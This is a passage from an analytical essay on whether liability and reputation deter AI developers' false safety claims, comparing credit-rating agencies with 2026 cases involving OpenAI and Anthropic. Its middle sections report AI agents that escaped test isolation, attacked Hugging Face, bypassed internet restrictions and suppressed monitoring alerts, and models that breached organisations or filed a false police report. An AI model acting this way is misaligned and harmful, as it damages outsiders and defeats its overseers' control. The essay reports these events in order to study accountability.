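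Concern for reputation is also hard to separate from fear of lawsuits, which would lower ratings by itself. Comparing industries helps, because the legal rules were the same in all of them. But an agency with more future profit at stake also has more to lose if the SEC suspends its registration, so the legal and reputational motives are strongest in the same cases. The act also followed a deep recession, which makes its effect harder to isolate, but Dimitrov and colleagues adjusted for economic conditions and found no similar change around the 2001 recession.

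One provision led the agencies to withdraw their ratings rather than lower them. It exposed them to the same liability as other experts if a company included their rating in its registration statement. Companies needed the agencies' consent to do this, and the agencies refused. The market for asset-backed securities, which are built from bundles of loans, froze, and the SEC suspended the provision for those securities. The provision stayed in force for corporate bonds, but the agencies avoided the liability by keeping their ratings out of the filings.

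The stricter law also affected companies that had said nothing false. Arthur and Rabarison (2021) found in *Unintended Consequences of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Rating Risk* that low-rated companies, for which another downgrade would be expensive, cut borrowing and investment compared with similar unrated companies.

Other research contradicts the idea that liability generally made ratings worse. Jankowitsch, Ottonello and Subrahmanyam, in *Regulation, Asset Complexity, and the Informativeness of Credit Ratings*, found that rating changes became more informative after the Dodd-Frank Act, except for highly complex assets. *The Impact of Dodd-Frank on Credit Ratings and Bond Yields* (2018) reports that Standard & Poor's ratings of US state governments became higher and more stable, with fewer downgrades. An agency afraid of looking generous would not have raised its ratings, though state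 finances were also recovering from the recession. The effect of liability seems to depend on what the agency is rating. The exception for complex assets suggests that liability may not make claims more informative when they concern AI models, which are harder to assess than most bonds.

### From ratings to AI safety claims

A rating agency sells only its opinions, so it has no business if nobody believes them, whereas a developer can still sell a capable model if nobody believes what it says about safety. In the first version of the rating example, where the agency was honest, a false rating earned 1 and put income worth 13.5 at risk. If only half of that income had depended on trust, the expected loss would have been about 0.7, less than the gain, and the agency would have lied. Developers may therefore need more outside pressure than rating agencies.

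The condition about other income also applies to AI companies, but only if the customers who provide that income care whether the company lies about AI. A technology company that earns most of its money from older products, and would lose some of those customers if it lied about AI, has more to protect than a company that depends on its latest model. If people would keep using a company's email service whatever it said about its AI models, the income from that service gives the company no extra reason to tell the truth.

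Competition may help less than expected. Dimitrov and colleagues cite research by Becker and Milbourn (2011) showing that Moody's and Standard & Poor's issued lower-quality ratings as Fitch gained market share. Customers could turn to another agency, but each agency had less future profit to lose by damaging its reputation. A price war between AI developers could also make a good reputation less valuable to them.

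Rating agencies were penalized for overly optimistic ratings. California's and New York's bans on false safety statements also cover exaggerated warnings, but an Attorney General is far more likely to sue a developer whose model caused a disaster than one whose warnings proved too pessimistic. Developers might respond by issuing more warnings that tell readers less, as the agencies seem to have done with corporate bonds. This would be harder to detect in developers' claims, which cover only a few models a year, than in ratings, which can be checked against thousands of bonds that eventually default or are repaid.

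Mathis and colleagues propose that a central platform, rather than the issuer, hire and pay the rating agency, so that an agency can't win business by giving generous ratings. In Illinois, by contrast, each AI developer hires its own auditor and can choose a different one the following year.

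## Whether AI developers have paid for safety statements that proved wrong

The studies of banks, polluters and fraudulent companies examined cases that authorities had already brought and mostly closed, while the comparable cases against AI developers have only just begun. OpenAI admits that its AI agents, models that carry out tasks with little human direction, attacked another company during testing. California accuses it of misleading the public about how closely it controlled those tests. Anthropic withdrew a safety promise in February 2026 and sold shares to the public nine months later. The record so far shows how fast some facts came out and how customers and investors responded, but the legal consequences are still unknown.

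### How the facts about OpenAI's tests came out

According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, with robust monitoring and test environments secure enough to keep the models from doing damage outside. This is the state's paraphrase, and OpenAI's exact words will matter in court.

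From July 11 to 13, 2026, about 700 agents running on experimental OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, an online platform where developers share AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the company discovered on July 20 that its agents were probably responsible. OpenAI announced the incident the next day, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). According to California, OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control of the agents only after Hugging Face told it about the attack.

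In a report on August 26, OpenAI acknowledged that the models had got past controls meant to isolate them and had compromised both Hugging Face's systems and parts of its own research infrastructure, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). It also published a report it had commissioned from outsiders. The Los Angeles Times reports that OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot" and promised more isolated test environments and quicker intervention.

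Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that OpenAI had also paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. After another agent got past internet restrictions on September 20, OpenAI announced a much broader pause covering its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). These pauses may have cost more than any fine the company is likely to face soon. But OpenAI bore that cost because its agents were unsafe, and a developer that had openly admitted its test controls were weak would have had the same reasons to stop.

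| From | To | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| End of the attack, July 13 | OpenAI's announcement, July 21 | 8 days |
| OpenAI's announcement | California's subpoena, September 30 | 71 days |
| OpenAI's announcement | California's lawsuit, November 16 | 118 days |

These delays are short compared with the year that exposure took in the running example. With a yearly discount factor of 0.9, waiting 118 days reduces the present value of a penalty by only about 3%. But a lawsuit is not yet a penalty, and a trial and appeals could add years.

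The delay between a statement and its exposure is harder to measure because it depends on which assurance a court examines and when OpenAI's practice stopped matching it. California alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs of trouble in the weeks before the attack. According to IBTimes UK, the state also alleges that OpenAI's models accessed non-public data from Australian government websites in June. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites press reports of an Australian intrusion dated September 23. If both describe the same event, it took about three to four months to become public. The attack on Hugging Face became public much sooner because Hugging Face, a technology company, noticed the attack and disclosed it.

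Many incidents may never have become public. California says OpenAI told state investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, at most a third of the known total. IBTimes UK points out that the larger number is OpenAI's own figure, not a count of confirmed cyberattacks. Some of the incidents may have been trivial.

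However, one public incident can be enough to discredit a general assurance. If each of 80 incidents independently had a 5% chance of becoming public, the chance that at least one would become public would be about 98%. A developer that often loses control of its agents while claiming to control them tightly is therefore likely to be found out, even if it conceals most of the incidents. Outsiders don't get these repeated chances to catch a developer that understates the risk of a disaster that has never happened.

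### What California has to prove

| Claim | Status in late November 2026 |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face | OpenAI admits it |
| OpenAI lost control of agents more than 80 times | California says OpenAI admitted it to investigators |
| OpenAI missed or ignored earlier warning signs | California alleges it |
| OpenAI's assurances about testing were misleading | California alleges it |
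| OpenAI obstructed the state's investigation | California alleges it, while OpenAI says it has engaged constructively |
| OpenAI broke the law | No court has ruled |

One of the two old legal grounds California relies on is the Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. To show that a statement was fraudulent, the state must prove that it was likely to deceive the public, but not that OpenAI intended to deceive anyone. The law therefore has no good-faith exception like the one in SB 53. The complaint's title page doesn't cite SB 53, whose ban on false statements about risk applies only to catastrophes far larger than the attack on Hugging Face.

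The state's other claim is public nuisance, conduct that interferes with rights shared by a whole community. According to IBTimes UK, the state argues that the potential harm from unsafe tests outweighs their social value. This claim could succeed even if everything OpenAI said was true, so a victory on nuisance alone would penalize OpenAI for its tests but do little to deter misleading statements about them.

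The state will have difficulty showing that OpenAI's vaguer statements were misleading. Investors lost their case against Cigna because its claims about compliance were too general to rely on, and OpenAI could argue the same about its claim of "robust" monitoring. A claim of constant oversight is easier to test. If the company learned from the victim about an attack that had lasted two and a half days, a judge may well question whether its oversight was constant.

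California wants court orders, repayments, the surrender of profits, and penalties of $2,500 per violation. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the penalties would apply to each defendant separately. The two named defendants are the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. The penalties would total $400,000 if a court counted one violation per defendant for each of 80 incidents, and $5 billion if it counted one per defendant for each of a million people who read a misleading statement. A court order could matter more than either amount if it stopped OpenAI from testing new models until the company had better controls.

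In its reply, as quoted by news organizations, OpenAI said that after the attack it published two reports, notified the affected organizations and strengthened its safeguards. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the lawsuit singled OpenAI out for a problem every major AI lab had identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Neither point addresses the allegation that OpenAI's earlier assurances were misleading.

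Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*, reports that the state also accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with little more than public material and redacted letters. If that is true, the lawsuit could produce documents that the subpoenas didn't, because each side can now demand them from the other. The complaint has already made public the figure of more than 80 incidents, which is the kind of information Shapira thinks markets need from litigation.

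The case could also discourage candor. The Associated Press reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta supports his argument with OpenAI's disclosure in October that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts, and with a later OpenAI research report on how hard capable models are to supervise. Other developers may decide to publish less about their failures. A court could reduce that effect by giving a company credit for what it disclosed voluntarily and reserving the heaviest penalties for what it concealed.

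The latest news of the case is a newsletter from six days after the suit was filed, in which Bonta repeated his claim that OpenAI had put growth and speed ahead of safety, according to Reuters' *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety*.

### Other investigations and lawsuits

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer-protection law, confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports that the agency wants marketing materials and documents on security incidents and safeguards. FTC lawyers could use these to compare what the companies told customers with what they knew. It is uncertain whether the FTC will act on what it finds. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also belongs to a White House task force that seems more interested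 in promoting the US AI industry than in regulating it.

Four nonprofit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in November under the same Unfair Competition Law that California is using. Among other things, they allege that Anthropic's models submitted a false report to the Philadelphia police. Private plaintiffs can't collect civil penalties under that law, and they can sue only if they have lost money or property, which advocacy groups may struggle to show.

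Before California sued, at least eight states had taken OpenAI to court over ChatGPT's effects on its users. Florida, which sued in June, wants a judge to stop the company from misrepresenting ChatGPT as safe, according to EPIC, a US privacy group. These suits concern harm to OpenAI's own users, so going by the British evidence on financial firms, they threaten its reputation more than an attack on another company does.

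The Midas Project, a watchdog, made the first public accusation under SB 53 in February 2026, a month after the law took effect. It claimed that OpenAI had released a coding model without safeguards that OpenAI's own safety framework required, Fortune (2026) reported. OpenAI disputed this. Only the Attorney General can seek SB 53's penalty, so a watchdog that finds a violation can publicize it but can't make the company pay.

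### The pledge Anthropic withdrew

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, sets out how the company manages the dangers of more capable models. It used to include a pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. A new version took effect on February 24, 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer commit to pausing if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

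The argument for the change is that one company's pause does little good if its rivals carry on, because the most careful developer would fall behind and less careful ones would build the most advanced models. Changing a promise in public is also more honest than keeping it on paper and breaking it in private. In Fudenberg and colleagues' model, the honest firm may announce lower quality as long as it then delivers what it announced.

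The argument against the change is that the pledge mattered only in the situation the new version exempts. A company far ahead of its rivals can pause without losing its lead. In a close race, pausing could put it behind and the temptation to skip safety work is greatest, so customers and the public most need a commitment then. Anthropic had also benefited for more than two years from whatever trust the pledge earned. If companies can gain trust by making a promise and then drop the promise before it becomes hard to keep, outsiders should give the next one less weight.

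California's law allows such changes if the developer publishes them with its reasons, so only people's opinion of Anthropic could make the withdrawal costly.

Nine months later, on the day its shares began trading, the company made what sounds like a stronger promise. Dario Amodei said that Anthropic would pace the training and release of its models, taking as long as it needed to be confident that they were safe, and would not bend to business or political pressure, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. The policy would let Anthropic continue in a close race with inadequate safeguards, which Amodei's promise would rule out. But the promise depends on the company's own confidence, and he gave no test that an outsider could apply. If Anthropic released a dangerous model, an accuser would have to show that its managers had doubted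 the model was safe to prove that the company had broken its word.

### What Anthropic told investors who could sue

Anthropic completed its share offering in November. Moran (2026) reports in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* that it sold 980 million shares at $83 each, raising $81.3 billion. CBS News (2026) calls this a record in *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. The total rose to $93.5 billion after the banks running the sale used their option to buy more shares.

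The October prospectus, with its 93 pages of risks, differed in tone from Amodei's promise. Investors can sue over a misleading prospectus without proving intent, but they are unlikely to sue over a warning about a danger that never materializes, so the company's lawyers had good reason to mention anything that might go wrong.

The same imbalance may have lowered corporate bond ratings after the Dodd-Frank Act, and it probably makes a prospectus less informative than its length suggests. Both careful and careless developers would warn that an accident could hurt their business, so investors learn little from the warning about which kind Anthropic is. They can learn more from statements about the past. In 2021, in *In re Alphabet*, a US appeals court held that a company can mislead investors by describing a risk as merely possible when it has already happened. A developer that warns about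 future security incidents therefore has to be careful about how its disclosures treat past ones.

On November 24, Anthropic's shares traded at $77.90, or $5.10 below the offering price. If the first buyers still held all of the roughly 1.13 billion shares sold, they were down about $5.7 billion, over 5,000 times SB 53's maximum penalty for one violation. They could recover that loss only if the prospectus was materially misleading, and they could not recover any part of it that Anthropic showed had other causes.

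Investors must sue over the prospectus within three years of the offering, which means by November 2029. A false claim about a slow-moving or rare risk could easily go undetected until after that deadline.

Anthropic listed its doubts in the prospectus, but Amodei made the company's boldest safety promise in a message published after the offering, so the strict rules on prospectuses may not apply to it. Private investors suing over the promise would probably have to prove fraud. Anthropic might also claim the protection that US law gives listed companies' forward-looking statements, though it is debatable whether a message on the first day of trading is separate from the offering.

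### Looking for lost trust

Anthropic's sales show no sign that customers punished it for dropping its pledge. Israel National News' *From record IPO to market surge* reports revenue of about $16.96 billion for the third quarter of 2026, 47% more than in the second, and $33.24 billion for the first nine months. These figures imply about $4.7 billion in the first quarter and $11.5 billion in the second, so revenue more than doubled in the quarter after the company withdrew the pledge.

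Growth that fast could hide a loss. If the change had driven away 5% of second-quarter revenue, growth would have been 143% instead of 156%, and nobody outside the company could have detected the loss. Better models and demand for Claude Code, its programming tool, increased sales at the same time. Anthropic also had a public dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models, which may have won it some customers and lost it others. Many customers had probably never heard of the pledge.

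The third quarter is a little more informative because it included the attack on Hugging Face and an admission by Anthropic. Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) that the company disclosed those breaches on July 30. Revenue still rose by $5.4 billion, after rising by $6.8 billion the quarter before. The smaller increase could reflect caution among customers, but it could equally reflect competition or a shortage of computing power.

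OpenAI's investors don't seem to have been put off either. Reuters reported in *OpenAI targets $30 billion funding at $1.4 trillion valuation* (2026) that the company was seeking money at a valuation 64% above its March valuation of $852 billion. That was a target, not a completed deal, and it came before California sued. The main victims of the attack were also outsiders. OpenAI said the incident had not affected its customer data or services, while Hugging Face said the agents had accessed five of its customers' datasets. OpenAI's customers therefore had little reason of their own to leave, which fits the finding that companies lose little reputation when they harm outsiders.

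Anthropic's share price provides a rough market test. Investors knew about the FTC subpoenas before the offering, and the nonprofits sued a week before trading began, but investors still paid more than the company's projected $70 to $78. The shares opened at $111.50 on November 19 and had lost all their gains five days later. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic's Record IPO Pop Has Vanished* mentions share sales by executives, cheaper rival models and doubts about spending on data centers. *Anthropic breaks below $83 IPO price as debut rally unravels* (2026) adds that technology shares in general had fallen sharply, and that Amodei had sold shares worth more than $280 million the day after the debut. Neither report attributes the fall to a safety statement, and too much happened in those four trading days for a researcher to isolate the effect of one.

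Google and Meta have been publicly traded for years, but their share prices are also an imprecise measure. Suppose AI models account for a tenth of such a company's value, and news of a false safety claim reduces that part's value by 5%. The shares would fall by 0.5%. If they typically move by 1.5% in a day for other reasons, researchers would need about 70 similar events for an 80% chance of detecting the effect. A flat share price after one incident therefore doesn't show that investors didn't care.

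Employees may react more strongly than customers because they know more. The California Attorney General quotes current and former OpenAI staff who warned of a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control". NDTV reported in September that Jacob Coxon, a researcher, had left Anthropic before his shares vested, warning that AI could kill everyone. Losing scarce researchers could hurt a developer more than losing some customers. However, these warnings were about the technology's dangers, and staff who fear the technology might leave even a developer that had described those dangers truthfully.

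### When one company's accident hurts the others

Anthropic warned in its prospectus that a serious incident involving any developer's most advanced AI could harm the whole industry's reputation. OpenAI's complaint that it had been singled out depends on the related idea that every major lab has the same problem.

If OpenAI is right about that, an incident is weaker evidence that the company was careless. Suppose outsiders think a developer is equally likely to be careful or careless, and careless developers have a 90% chance of losing control of an agent in a year. An incident raises the probability that the developer is careless from 50% to 90% if careful developers have a 10% chance of losing control, but only to 60% if they have a 60% chance. In the second case, customers would mainly learn that AI agents are hard to control. They would still have reason to think worse of a company that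 had told them otherwise.

Shared reputation weakens the deterrent. In the running example, a 50% chance of exposure after a year made the expected loss of trust 13.5, enough to deter a lie worth 10. If there is also a 10% chance each year that a rival's accident destroys trust in every developer, the expected loss falls to about 6.4, which is too little to deter the lie. The liar also ignores the damage it does to its rivals. If exposure made each of five developers lose 30, the industry would lose 150, but the liar would count only its own 30.

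If customers who lose trust in one AI developer move to another, developers profit when a competitor's false claim is exposed, so they have a reason to look for one. But if those customers lose faith in AI altogether, exposing a competitor also hurts the company that does it, and developers may prefer to keep quiet. Anthropic's revenue grew during the quarter of the Hugging Face attack, which suggests that customers were not abandoning the industry, but doesn't show whether any moved from OpenAI to Anthropic. The attack was also far smaller than the kind of accident the prospectus described.

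A shared reputation also gives companies a reason to want rules that bind all of them. Amodei's September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* urged the whole industry to slow down, which would protect Anthropic from its rivals' accidents without letting them get ahead. A cartel protecting its profits might also want an industry-wide slowdown, so it is hard to infer the motive from the proposal.

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed a White House accord on AI. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that the accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. It is a voluntary promise, and no court can penalize a company for ignoring it.

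A company that breaks the accord therefore risks only its reputation, unless it lies about having complied. If it tells customers that an outside auditor has approved its controls when none has, the FTC or a state could treat that as an ordinary deceptive claim about a past event. Saying nothing would be safer, and Wang and colleagues found that developers often published little evidence that they had kept their earlier promises to the White House.
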